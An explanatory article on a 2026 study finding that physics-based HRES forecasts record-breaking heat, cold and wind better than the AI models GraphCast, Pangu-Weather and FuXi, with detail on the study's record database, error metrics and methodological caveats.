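# The 2026 Geneva–Karlsruhe study of AI weather forecasts for record-breaking extremes

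## How AI and physics-based models forecast the weather

The Geneva–Karlsruhe study compared how well artificial intelligence (AI) models and a conventional physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that three leading AI models did worse on these records than HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models underestimated both the intensity and the number of records. Across all weather, they mostly did better than HRES.

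The AI models rely on physics-based models in two ways. They learned from data that a physics-based model helped to make, and they start each forecast from a state of the atmosphere that a physics-based system prepared. Much of the later argument about the study depends on these links.

### Forecasting with equations

A physics-based forecast, also called numerical weather prediction, has two stages. The first is data assimilation, in which a forecasting centre works out the present state of the whole atmosphere. Measurements from weather stations, satellites and aircraft leave large gaps, so the centre starts with a short forecast made a few hours earlier and adjusts it to fit the new measurements as well as possible. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, fits measurements taken over a window of several hours. The result is a complete grid of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity, which is the starting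 state for the forecast.

In the second stage, a supercomputer calculates how that state changes over time. It solves equations for the motion of air, for heat and for the conservation of mass in each grid cell, in short time steps. Some processes, such as the rising air inside a thundercloud, are smaller than a grid cell, so the model uses approximate formulas for them. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists these formulas among the main sources of error in physics-based forecasts, along with the amount of computation required, which limits how fine the grid can be.

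HRES is ECMWF's single best run of this kind. Its grid cells are about 9 kilometres wide, and it divides the atmosphere into 137 levels. Meteorologists widely regard it as the best physics-based global forecast, so developers of AI models compare their models with it. Its software, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), takes about an hour on 11,664 processor cores to produce its ten-day forecast.

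HRES is a deterministic forecast, meaning it gives one value for each place and time. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow, and after a week two runs that began almost alike can differ widely. ECMWF therefore also runs the IFS ensemble, which consists of one control run and 50 runs with slightly altered starting conditions and physics. The ensemble gives a probabilistic forecast, a range of outcomes with their probabilities. If 10 of 50 runs put tomorrow's temperature in a city above 40 °C, the raw forecast probability is 20%. Until June 2023, the ensemble used an 18-kilometre grid, coarser than that of HRES, because 51 runs at full detail required too much computing power.

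ECMWF no longer has a separate product called HRES. According to ECMWF's *Description of the upgrade*, the centre first made HRES and the ensemble's control run identical, then decided to keep only one of them, under the name "ENS control". The change took effect on 12 May 2026, thirteen days after the study appeared (ECMWF, 2026). The study's forecasts date from 2018 and 2020, when HRES was still a separate product.

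### ERA5 and HRES-fc0

Forecasters can also apply data assimilation to past weather. ERA5 is ECMWF's hourly reconstruction, or reanalysis, of global weather from 1940 to the present, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, in *Global reanalysis*, describe how ECMWF builds it with 4D-Var and one fixed version of the IFS, Cycle 41r2 from 2016. ECMWF keeps the version fixed because a software upgrade could otherwise look like a change in the weather. ERA5 blends measurements with short physics-based forecasts, so its values are estimates rather than direct measurements. Nearly all AI weather models learn from it.

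HRES-fc0 is a second estimate of past weather, made up of the starting state of every HRES forecast ("fc0" stands for forecast step zero). Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) built it in *GraphCast* so that HRES could be compared fairly with AI models. HRES does not start from ERA5, so scoring it against ERA5 would count an error before the forecast had moved forward at all. Against HRES-fc0 its starting error is zero, as it is for AI models that start from ERA5 and are scored against ERA5. The convention since then has been to score each model against its own reference, and Zhang and colleagues followed it in their main comparison.

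The two datasets differ in the measurements they use as well as in software version. For midnight and noon UTC, ERA5 uses measurements taken up to nine hours after the moment it describes, while HRES-fc0 uses measurements taken up to three hours after. An AI model that starts from ERA5 at those times therefore has some information from the future that HRES lacks. Zhang and colleagues used those starting times and point out that the mismatch puts HRES at a disadvantage, although HRES still outperformed the AI models.

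### Three neural networks

An AI weather model is a neural network (a large adjustable function) that computes the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. It contains no equations of motion. Developers train it by giving it the ERA5 state from one moment, comparing its output with the ERA5 state a few hours later, and adjusting its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across decades of data. Training is slow and takes a lot of computing power, but the trained model can then produce a forecast in seconds or minutes.

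Each model then computes the state six hours ahead, uses that output as the new input to compute the next six hours, and so on. Lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes. A forecast that starts at noon on Monday and describes noon on Wednesday has a lead time of two days. Errors build up over the steps because every step after the first starts from an imperfect input. The three models in the study handle this buildup differently.

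Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. It takes as input the current state and the state six hours earlier, each with 227 quantities at about a million grid points. The network computes a change and adds it to the latest state, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast. Lam and colleagues trained it on ERA5 data for 1979–2017, first on single steps and then on longer sequences of up to twelve, so that it also learned to limit errors when run on its own output for three days. A ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one specialised chip.

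Pangu-Weather, developed at Huawei Cloud, reduces the number of steps instead. In *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained four separate networks on the same 39 years of data, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The model always uses the longest step that fits the remaining time. A 56-hour forecast takes two steps of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1. A one-week forecast takes seven steps, compared with 168 using the one-hour network alone. However, forecasts for neighbouring hours may come from different networks and not join up smoothly.

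FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, is a chain of three networks. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (*FuXi*, 2023) reasoned that no single network does best at both short and long lead times, because training on longer sequences of forecast steps improves forecasts for later days but worsens those for early days. They tuned one network for days 0–5, a second for days 5–10 and a third for days 10–15. The second and third networks each start from the last output of the previous one. The team trained the networks on data from 1979–2015 and used data from 2016 and 2017 to check progress.

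Some of the study's test forecasts differ from these descriptions. The GraphCast forecasts for 2020 come from a version that its developers also trained on 2018 and 2019, so some values that count as records against 1979–2017 were not records relative to its training data. Zhang and colleagues also tested "operational" variants, which are meant for real-time use. The GraphCast variant had further training on HRES-fc0 for 2016–2021, a period that includes the test years. If these differences had any effect, they should have helped GraphCast.

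None of the three networks can start from raw measurements. Each needs a complete grid as input, and in practice that grid comes from a physics-based assimilation system. Research uses ERA5, and daily forecasting uses ECMWF's operational starting state. Lam and colleagues wrote that their approach was no replacement for traditional methods, and Chen and colleagues listed the dependence as a limitation that they hoped to remove. Sun, Zhong and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the FuXi team, have since presented what they call a "data-to-forecast" system in *FuXi Weather* (2024). Most AI systems still start from physics-based assimilation, as Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan note in *ECMWF Newsletter #183*.

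For some years, ECMWF ran outside AI models alongside its own, starting each from the IFS. Its May 2026 upgrade of the IFS changed the character of the starting states. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) treat the upgrade as a test of how well the outside models cope with a change in their underlying data. The upgrade's effect on those models led ECMWF to stop running them in real time. ECMWF adapted its own AI model, the AIFS, to the new version of the IFS and runs it alongside the physics-based system.

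### How forecasters measure error

The usual score for a deterministic forecast is the root mean square error, or RMSE. For forecasts *f* and outcomes *o* at many places and times, with a weight *w* for each,

RMSE = √( Σ *w* (*f* − *o*)² ÷ Σ *w* )

Cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles, so the weights keep the Arctic from counting for far more than its share of the Earth's area. Lower values are better, and the result has the same unit as the forecast.

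Suppose a model forecasts 30, 24 and 35 °C for three cities of equal weight, and the actual temperatures are 31, 23 and 40 °C. The errors are −1, +1 and −5 °C. Their squares are 1, 1 and 25, which average 9, so the RMSE is the square root of 9, or 3 °C. The average size of the errors is only 2.3 °C. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors more weight, and here the largest error contributes 25 of the 27 units in the sum. One of the three forecasts in this example has a large error, but record-breaking values are so rare in a global average over a year that a model can forecast them badly and still score well.

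RMSE also does not show the direction of an error, since −5 and +5 count the same. To see whether a model runs too cool or too warm, forecasters look at the bias, the average of the errors with their signs kept. For the three cities, the bias is −1.7 °C.

Squared error is also used as a training target. A network trained to minimise it learns to predict the conditional mean, which is the average of all outcomes possible given the starting information. This average is milder than the most extreme of those outcomes. GraphCast was trained this way. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were instead trained to minimise absolute error, for which the best single prediction is the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. When the possible outcomes are spread roughly symmetrically, the median is close to the mean.

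### What forecasters believed before the study

By 2023, AI models had strong average scores. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast had lower error than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Bi and colleagues reported that Pangu-Weather's errors were typically 10% lower than those of the IFS. Chen and colleagues found that FuXi produced useful forecasts of temperature near the ground up to 14.5 days ahead, compared with 10 days for HRES.

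The evidence on extremes was thinner and less consistent. Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on heat in the top 2% for the place, month and time of day. GraphCast separated these cases from ordinary ones better than HRES at five and ten days ahead, but HRES was better at twelve hours. Bi and colleagues followed 88 tropical cyclones from 2018 and found that Pangu-Weather's three-day forecasts missed the storm centre by an average of 120 kilometres, against 162 for HRES. They called the comparison "somewhat unfair" because Pangu-Weather had started from ERA5 and HRES from its operational state. They also warned that smooth AI forecasts may understate how severe extreme weather will be.

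Most of these tests concerned moderate extremes, such as values in the top 2%, which occur about once in fifty readings. The study defines a record as a value beyond all of the roughly 4,700 ERA5 readings for one place and one calendar month from 1979 to 2017, with four readings a day. Forecasting moderate extremes well is weak evidence that a model can forecast records, because the training data include many moderate extremes for that place and season but nothing as extreme as a record.

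Most studies beyond the moderate thresholds covered single events, and their results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which AI models made the strongest tropical cyclones too weak, and a case in which GraphCast forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in April 2024 well. A single event cannot show which result is typical. Evidence was still limited at the end of October 2026. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and found AI models competitive on extremes within the range of their training data, though with a smaller lead than on average scores. For record-breaking events, the review relied on one systematic global evaluation and several case studies.

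### The authors and the publication

The four authors combine statistics with climate science. Zhongwei Zhang, the first author, was a postdoctoral researcher in Sebastian Engelke's group at the University of Geneva before moving to the Institute of Statistics at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Engelke is a professor at Geneva's Research Institute for Statistics and Information Science. Erich Fischer works at ETH Zurich's Institute for Atmospheric and Climate Science. Jakob Zscheischler works at the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research in Leipzig and at TU Dresden.

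Zhang, Fischer and colleagues first released the study as a preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, on 21 August 2025. They stated the main result there in nearly the same words as in the final abstract. *Science Advances* published the final version on 29 April 2026, with "physics-based" replacing "numerical" in the title. By then the three AI models were about three years old.

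The universities' publicity made the study's claim broader than it was. The headline of Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) leaves out the word "record-breaking", though the text below includes it. University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* opens with torrential rain and supercell thunderstorms, which the study did not test.

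## How the study built its database of record-breaking events

Zhang and colleagues needed many cases outside the range of the AI models' training data to find out how the models typically handle unprecedented weather. They collected these from 2018 and 2020 by selecting readings that broke the 1979–2017 record for their place and calendar month. In a May 2026 talk, they presented this definition as a way to mark the edge of the models' "training domain".

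Engelke told Tandon (2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*) that the method was a "protocol" he hoped others would use. Several groups have since used modified versions of it.

### Thresholds and events

Zhang and colleagues started with ERA5 data on a grid of 0.25-degree cells, each about 28 kilometres on a side at the equator. They kept only cells that are more than half land. They also dropped everything south of 60° S because some of the AI models behaved erratically around Antarctica. This left 244,450 cells. Dropping Antarctica removed many cells for its area, because grid cells get narrower towards the poles. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, applied the same land rule but kept Antarctica, and had 351,848 cells.

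For each cell the authors used the air temperature two metres above the ground and the wind speed ten metres above it, at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. Each reading describes one moment, so it is neither a daily maximum nor a gust. For each calendar month they then found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in all 39 years. For heat, the threshold *r* for cell *s* and month *m* is

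*r*(*s*, *m*) = max *x*(*s*, *t*), over all times *t* in month *m* of 1979–2017

where *x*(*s*, *t*) is the temperature in cell *s* at time *t*. For wind, *x* is the wind speed, and for cold the minimum replaces the maximum. With three kinds of record and twelve months, each cell has 36 thresholds, which makes about 8.8 million in all.

The next step was to go through the test year at 00 and 12 UTC and collect every reading that passes its threshold. A reading is a heat record if

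*x*(*s*, *t*) > *r*(*s*, *m*(*t*))

where *m*(*t*) is the month in which *t* falls. A cold record has to be below its threshold.

The study's example is a cell at 37.5° north and 121° west, in California's Central Valley. Its heat threshold for August is the highest of 4,836 temperatures (39 years, 31 days, four readings a day). A heatwave hit the western United States in August 2020, and the study's plot marks which of that month's 62 readings at 00 and 12 UTC were above the threshold. In California, 00 UTC is 5 p.m. in summer, so the readings include the late-afternoon heat.

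For each record, the study then tests the forecasts that started between 12 hours and ten days earlier, so the same records can be used for every lead time.

### How many records there were

Each cell had 732 readings in 2020, at 00 and 12 UTC each day, for a total of about 178.9 million combinations of cell and time. Few of these were records, as the table shows. Its last two columns give the counts from two variants of the method. One uses a 31-day window instead of the calendar month, and the other takes the 2020 readings from HRES-fc0 instead of ERA5.

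| Type of record | Records in ERA5, 2020 | Share of all cell-times | With 31-day window | Records in HRES-fc0, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 0.091% | 90,471 | 170,136 |
| Cold | 32,991 | 0.018% | 18,054 | 109,155 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 0.030% | not given | 338,235 |

About one reading in 1,100 was a heat record, one in 3,400 a wind record and one in 5,400 a cold record.

Heat records outnumbered cold records by almost five to one. The likely cause is warming, since the two would be about equally common in a stable climate. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that land areas now break heat records several times more often than they would in a stable climate.

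### What counts as a record

Few single readings break a record, but years that contain one are not rare. If the climate did not change, each of 40 years would be equally likely to hold a given cell's highest January temperature, so a new year would have a 1 in 40 chance of beating the previous 39. Over twelve months, counting all four daily readings, an average cell would set a new monthly heat record about 0.3 times a year. Many events in the database are therefore far more common than a once-in-a-century disaster.

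A heat record also need not be a hot day, because each record is for one variable, in one cell, in one calendar month. If the warmest January reading for a cell is 14 °C, a January afternoon at 14.1 °C is a heat record, though it would not call for a warning. Even if a model's training data include no January reading of 14.1 °C in that cell, they include that temperature there in April and in warmer places in January.

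The database also has no minimum margin by which an event must beat the old record. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025), a review led by one of the study's authors, uses the term "record-shattering" for events that beat the old record by a large margin. The database includes both these events and records broken by a hundredth of a degree. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues also looked at the record exceedance, the margin by which a reading passes the old record.

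They measured this margin in degrees or metres per second, which makes it hard to compare across climates. One degree above the old record is a bigger departure in the tropics, where temperatures vary little, than in Siberia. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore divide the margin by the year-to-year standard deviation of the local monthly maximum. A reading one degree above the record has a "depth" of 2 where that standard deviation is 0.5 °C, but only 0.4 where it is 2.5 °C.

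The database includes records from well-known events, such as the Siberian heatwave of early 2020 and the American heatwave of that August. It also includes tens of thousands of cases that Dumé (2026) calls "less-heralded" in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*. But it includes none of the five disasters that Zhang and colleagues name at the start of their paper. The winter storms Lothar (1999) and Kyrill (2007) and the heatwaves in Europe (2003) and Russia (2010) fall in the training period, and the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021 came after the test years.

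### Why the thresholds stay fixed

Zhang and colleagues kept each threshold fixed even when a later reading beat it, because the AI models are not retrained during the test period, so a new extreme in 2018 cannot help a model forecast 2020. This makes sense for testing the models beyond their training data, but it departs from the everyday meaning of "record". If five days of a heatwave all pass the 1979–2017 maximum, all five count, even if the first day was the hottest. A reading in 2020 can also count even if the same place was hotter in 2019 or in the 1950s.

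The argument for fixed thresholds is weaker for GraphCast's 2020 forecasts, because that version's training data included 2018 and 2019. The study's 2018 forecasts came from a version trained only on data up to 2017, so 2018 is the cleaner test for GraphCast.

### The choice of years and variables

The study chose its years based on which forecasts were available. It took all its forecasts from WeatherBench 2, a public archive for comparing weather models, which had GraphCast forecasts only for 2018 and 2020 and FuXi forecasts only for 2020. The study therefore did not test 2019, and its 2018 results do not cover FuXi. Access is a wider problem in this field. Zhang told Dumé that some of the newest AI models come from big technology companies and are not public.

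The two years studied, 2018 and 2020, are a small sample of the world's weather, but they cover opposite shifts in the tropical Pacific. The Pacific moved from La Niña to El Niño during 2018 and the other way during 2020. These are the cool and warm phases of a cycle that strongly affects where temperature records fall. Zhang and colleagues also expect their results to hold for later years, because AI models tend to do worse the further the test year is from the training years, but they did not test this. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since applied the same 1979–2017 thresholds to 2022, with a partly different set of models, in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*

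The study excluded precipitation, as Lam and colleagues had done in their evaluation of GraphCast, because ERA5's precipitation data have substantial regional biases and depend heavily on grid resolution. A record in such data could easily be an error in ERA5. The omission matters for anyone applying the results to floods. Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University, who commented on the study for Tandon, said extreme rainfall is hard to model and observe, and called it an important area for future research. The land-only rule also excludes storms at sea, including tropical cyclones until they reach the coast.

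### The effect of the time of day

The thresholds come from four readings a day, but the main test uses only two because ECMWF's HRES forecasts from 06 and 18 UTC run for only 3.75 days and WeatherBench 2 has AI forecasts only from 00 and 12 UTC. The researchers also used lead times in multiples of 12 hours so that they could compare forecasts at hours when ERA5 draws on the same span of later measurements.

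This choice affects where records appear on the map. In Buenos Aires, 18 UTC is 3 p.m., close to the hottest part of the day, while 12 UTC is 9 a.m. and 00 UTC is 9 p.m. The afternoon readings set the heat threshold there, and the morning and evening readings used in the test year almost never exceed it. In Jakarta, the hot reading is at 06 UTC, which is 1 p.m. local time. Zhang and colleagues found few or no records in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia. When they repeated the test with lead times of 6 hours, 18 hours and so on, which end at 06 and 18 UTC, they found more records in these regions. HRES still had the lower errors at almost all lead times.

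A single threshold for all hours also excludes most night-time heat, because a night can be the warmest on record and still be cooler than an ordinary hot afternoon. Hot nights are dangerous because they keep people from recovering from the heat of the day. Wessel and colleagues set a separate threshold for each hour of the day, so a midnight reading has to exceed only earlier midnight readings. They counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022, nearly four times the original database's figure for 2020. The hourly thresholds account for only part of that difference, because the year is different and their area includes Antarctica.

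### Calendar months and the 31-day window

Calendar months are a crude way to divide up the seasons. In much of the Northern Hemisphere, late April is warmer than early April, so a warm 30 April can set a monthly record without being very unusual for the time of year. An equally unusual 1 May is less likely to set a record because it is compared with the warmer days later in May.

The final version of the paper includes a check that was not in the preprint. For each day of the year, the authors took the highest and lowest ERA5 values from a 31-day window centered on that day. With this method, 2020 had 90,471 heat records and 18,054 cold records, about 45% fewer of each. Roughly 70% of them were also monthly records.

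Only about 39% of the original heat and cold records remain when the season is matched more closely. The rest count as records only because the original method groups days by calendar month. The window also adds some events that the monthly method misses, such as an exceptional first day of May. The choice of method greatly changes the set of events, but HRES still forecast the records better than the AI models did.

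### Records in HRES-fc0

For the operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, the authors built another set of records by comparing 2020 readings from HRES-fc0 with the same ERA5 thresholds. The number of heat records rose only slightly, from 162,751 to 170,136. Cold records more than tripled, to 109,155, and wind records rose more than sixfold, to 338,235.

The study suggests the finer grid of HRES as a possible explanation. This is plausible because a grid with 9-kilometre cells can separate a windy ridge or a cold valley from its surroundings, whereas ERA5 blends them together, which makes the extremes milder.

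If this is right, many of the additional records are not unprecedented weather. For example, if HRES-fc0 always gave a certain ridge 3 metres per second more wind than ERA5 does, an ordinary storm could exceed the ERA5 record there every winter. Taking the thresholds from HRES-fc0 as well would avoid this problem, but Van Velthoven and colleagues note that no comparable historical archive of it exists. The ERA5 set does not have the problem because its thresholds and test readings come from the same system.

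### One heatwave, thousands of records

There is also less independent evidence than the large counts suggest, because weather systems are far bigger than grid cells and last for days. For example, a heatwave covering a million square kilometres at the latitude of northern Italy would span about 1,800 cells. If it passed the thresholds in each cell once a day for five days, it would add about 9,000 heat records, more than 5% of the total for 2020. The same area contains even more cells further north, with about three times as many at 70° N as at the equator. The study gives these narrower cells less weight when averaging errors, but not when counting records.

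The same grid cell can also appear in the database many times. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which also uses monthly records, some grid points exceeded their heat records more than 70 times during the evaluation period.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the largest exceedance per month in each cell, so that a long heatwave would not count many times in the same place. HRES still performed best at almost all lead times. They did not correct for the same event counting in several neighbouring cells, which they left to future research.

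The overlap matters most for the study's confidence intervals, which come from a formula that divides by the number of records as if each were independent evidence. Biegert and colleagues, who use the same approach, warn that it assumes errors are independent in space and time and that the true intervals are probably wider. Zhang and colleagues also resampled the data 1,000 times and got similar intervals, but resampling does not help if it treats each record as independent. Wessel and colleagues instead resample whole blocks of five days, which keeps most of a heatwave together. The 162,751 heat records must come from far fewer separate weather events, though the number is unknown.

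## What the study found about the three AI models

Zhang and colleagues judged the forecasts by how far they were from the actual temperature or wind speed and by whether they predicted a record.

### Errors on all weather and on records

Zhang and colleagues first calculated the RMSE for all weather, using every land cell outside Antarctica at 00 and 12 UTC throughout 2020. GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. For wind, all three AI models had lower errors than HRES at nearly all lead times.

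The researchers then kept only the forecasts for times when a record was broken. In these cases, HRES had lower errors than every AI model for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. The gap was widest at short lead times. Beyond five days, HRES was still generally better, but by a smaller margin. Fischer told Tandon that the result was "not unexpected".

Zhang and colleagues plotted these errors but did not list them. Van Velthoven and colleagues give figures for a similar comparison of the same four models in 2020. They used grid cells six times as wide and took the old records from 1979–2019, so they do not present their work as an exact replication. The table shows the RMSE values they report for two-day forecasts over land, with records taken from ERA5. They score HRES against HRES-fc0 and the AI models against ERA5, as in the original study's main comparison.

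| Model | All temperatures (°C) | Heat records (°C) | Cold records (°C) | All wind (m/s) | Wind records (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 0.98 | 1.42 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.48 | 2.26 | 0.63 | 1.60 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.42 | 1.91 | 0.57 | 1.50 |

Across all weather, the four models have similar errors in two-day forecasts, though HRES is slightly more accurate for temperature. The AI models generally compare better with HRES at longer lead times. For record-breaking events, the AI models' errors are about 1.3 to 1.8 times those of HRES.

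The low HRES error on heat records, 0.87 °C, is partly due to the evaluation method. ERA5 determines which cases count as records, but HRES forecasts are compared with temperatures from HRES-fc0, which may be milder than those in ERA5. If HRES-fc0 also determines the records for HRES, the HRES error rises to 1.16 °C, still below the 1.42 °C for GraphCast and FuXi. The choice of reference matters even more when all four models are evaluated against the same dataset, because their ranking on temperature then depends on which dataset is used.

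### Hot records too cool, cold records too warm

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the bias, to see the direction of the errors. Over all weather in 2020, the biases were small. GraphCast's temperature forecasts were slightly too cool, as were those of HRES and Pangu-Weather at long lead times, though by less. FuXi's were too warm beyond seven days. All four models slightly underestimated wind speed.

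The AI models forecast hot records too cool, cold records too warm and windy records too calm. The researchers mapped GraphCast's two-day forecast error for the largest heat record in each grid cell. The forecasts were too cool across the tropics, the subtropics and higher latitudes, although different weather patterns cause heat records in these regions. Pangu-Weather and FuXi showed similar patterns. HRES forecasts were more evenly split between too warm and too cool.

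Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the errors depended on the margin by which a record was broken. They recalculated the RMSE and the bias for records that beat the old value by at least a given margin, and raised that margin step by step. For all three kinds of record, the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology quotes Zhang as saying that the models' underestimation also grows with the margin.

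The authors conclude that bias was the main source of the AI models' error. This follows from how the two measures are related:

RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors

When records were exceeded by a large margin, most of the AI models' root-mean-square error (RMSE) came from bias. For HRES, bias was not the main source of error, particularly on cold and wind records. A hypothetical model whose forecasts for large heat records are 3 °C too cool on average, with errors that vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, has an RMSE of √(9 + 2.25), or about 3.4 °C, and most of it comes from the bias. If the bias were only 0.5 °C, the same variation would give an RMSE of about 1.6 °C, mostly from the variation.

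Both the preprint and the final paper report that HRES also underestimated some types of records, but by far less than the AI models did. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues described its error for heat and cold records as nearly constant regardless of how far the record was exceeded, with mild underestimation only for wind. The final paper describes the error as nearly constant only for cold records and reports mild underestimation for both heat and wind.

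Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if their forecasts had an "implicit (soft) cap" at some local value. A model with a hard cap at the old record could never forecast a new one, and its error would be at least 4 °C whenever a reading was 4 °C above the old record. The AI models did forecast some new records, so any cap must be soft, making higher values less likely without ruling them out. Zhang and colleagues take the pattern as strong evidence that the models have trouble extrapolating, though Van Velthoven and colleagues show that even an ideal forecast of the average can underestimate outcomes by a growing amount as more extreme outcomes are selected.

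The far ends of these curves are also based on few cases. Each point includes every record beyond a given margin, so the sample shrinks as the margin grows. In the coarser comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues, only 62 of 7,754 heat records and 10 of 1,084 cold records in 2020 beat the old value by more than two local standard deviations. Many of these cases can come from neighbouring cells in the same heatwave or cold spell, so the general upward slope is better supported than the exact error at the largest margins.

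### Too few records

A forecast can be several degrees off and still correctly predict that a record will be broken. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested whether each forecast passed the old record by any margin.

The AI models forecast fewer records than ERA5 contained. HRES forecast about as many as HRES-fc0 contained, but it forecast slightly too many heat records at short lead times. Pangu-Weather's count rose and fell from one lead time to the next because the model switches between its 6-hour and 24-hour networks.

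Van Velthoven and colleagues again give these figures on their coarser grid. Two days ahead, GraphCast forecast 3,888 heat records, about half of the 7,754 in ERA5. Pangu-Weather and FuXi each forecast about 60% of the ERA5 total. HRES forecast 5,489, about a third more than the 4,102 in HRES-fc0. Ten days ahead, FuXi forecast only 38 wind records, compared with 2,676 in ERA5.

A model can forecast the right number of records and still put them in the wrong places or on the wrong days. Two measures capture this:

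precision = correctly forecast records ÷ all forecast records

recall = correctly forecast records ÷ all records that fell

Suppose the weather breaks 100 records, and a model forecasts 60 records, of which 40 come true. The 20 false alarms lower its precision to 40 out of 60, or 67%, and the 60 missed records lower its recall to 40 out of 100, or 40%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models had low recall. The next table gives precision and recall for Van Velthoven and colleagues' two-day forecasts. HRES is again scored on records in HRES-fc0, and the AI models on records in ERA5.

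| Model | Heat: precision | Heat: recall | Cold: precision | Cold: recall | Wind: precision | Wind: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 44% | 68% | 61% | 46% | 50% | 43% |
| GraphCast | 74% | 34% | 66% | 32% | 62% | 22% |
| Pangu-Weather | 68% | 37% | 60% | 31% | 50% | 22% |
| FuXi | 68% | 38% | 56% | 37% | 70% | 24% |

GraphCast missed about two-thirds of the heat records, but when it forecast one, it was right about three times out of four. HRES caught about two-thirds of its heat records, but more than half of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms. These figures alone do not show which model better distinguishes records from ordinary weather, because GraphCast might do as well as HRES if its forecasts were a little warmer.

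### Precision-recall curves

To separate a model's ability to pick out records from its caution, Zhang and colleagues shifted all of its forecasts up or down and calculated precision and recall again each time. Lam and colleagues had used a similar method to test GraphCast on moderate extremes. The shift depends on a number called the gain:

scaled forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation of the forecasts

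The researchers varied the gain from −1.5 to 1.5. They used the 2020 forecasts to calculate the standard deviation separately for each model, variable, cell, month and lead time. Suppose the old record is 38 °C, the model forecasts 36 °C, and its forecasts for that cell and month have a standard deviation of 4 °C. A gain of 0 leaves the forecast at 36 °C, below the record. A gain of 0.75 adds 3 °C, so the forecast becomes 39 °C and counts as a predicted record.

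Raising the gain makes a model forecast more heat records. The model catches more of the real ones, so recall rises, but it usually also gives more false alarms, so precision falls. Plotting precision against recall for every gain produces a curve, and one model is better than another if its curve has higher precision at the same recall.

HRES had a better curve than GraphCast for all three kinds of record at every lead time, and the results for Pangu-Weather and FuXi were similar. This is stronger evidence against the AI models than their low counts, because a higher gain would correct GraphCast's forecasts if their only fault were being too mild by the same number of standard deviations everywhere. The result also contrasts with GraphCast's earlier success on moderate heat.

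The standard deviation measures how much a model's forecasts vary during a month, not how uncertain a particular forecast is, so a day with settled weather gets the same shift as a day with an approaching front. The gain also cannot correct an error that grows during the most extreme weather, because it moves all forecasts for a cell and month by the same amount.

A more serious problem is that the two sets of curves use different records. GraphCast's curves use the records in ERA5, while those for HRES use the records in HRES-fc0, which has far more of them for wind and cold. High precision is generally easier to reach when the event is more common. Some of the extra records may also come from the finer detail of HRES-fc0, which HRES can forecast because it has the same level of detail. This problem affects the heat comparison less, because the two datasets have similar numbers of heat records.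 For cold and wind, part of HRES's advantage may come from the difference between the datasets.

### Whether the AI models make the same errors

Zhang and colleagues also coded each forecast as 1 if it passed the old record and 0 if it did not, and did the same for ERA5 and HRES-fc0. They then calculated the correlations between these series for two-day forecasts. Unlike precision and recall, this measure also takes into account the many cases in which a model correctly forecasts no record.

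HRES correlated more strongly with HRES-fc0 than the AI models did with ERA5. The AI models' forecasts were positively correlated with each other. The authors conclude that the AI models tend to make errors on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data.

The positive correlations are weak evidence for shared errors. Two models that can both forecast records will often agree because they are both right. Suppose each model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual records, and the models have nothing else in common. Their forecasts will still have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, with each other. Only a correlation above that level would point to shared errors. A more direct test would compare the models' missed records and false alarms.

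In the final paper, Zhang and colleagues add a statistical test of whether these series are independent. Every pair gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, so none appear to be independent. The result adds little, because any two forecasts with some skill should be related, and the test also treats neighbouring cells as separate evidence.

### How certain the error estimates are

The study's graphs show 95% confidence bands around each RMSE. Leaving out the area weights, the formula for their limits is approximately

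RMSE ± 1.96 × *σ* ÷ (2 × RMSE × √*n*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the squared errors and *n* is the number of records. The bands are narrow because *n* is large, at 162,751 for heat. But the formula counts all the records from one heatwave as independent.

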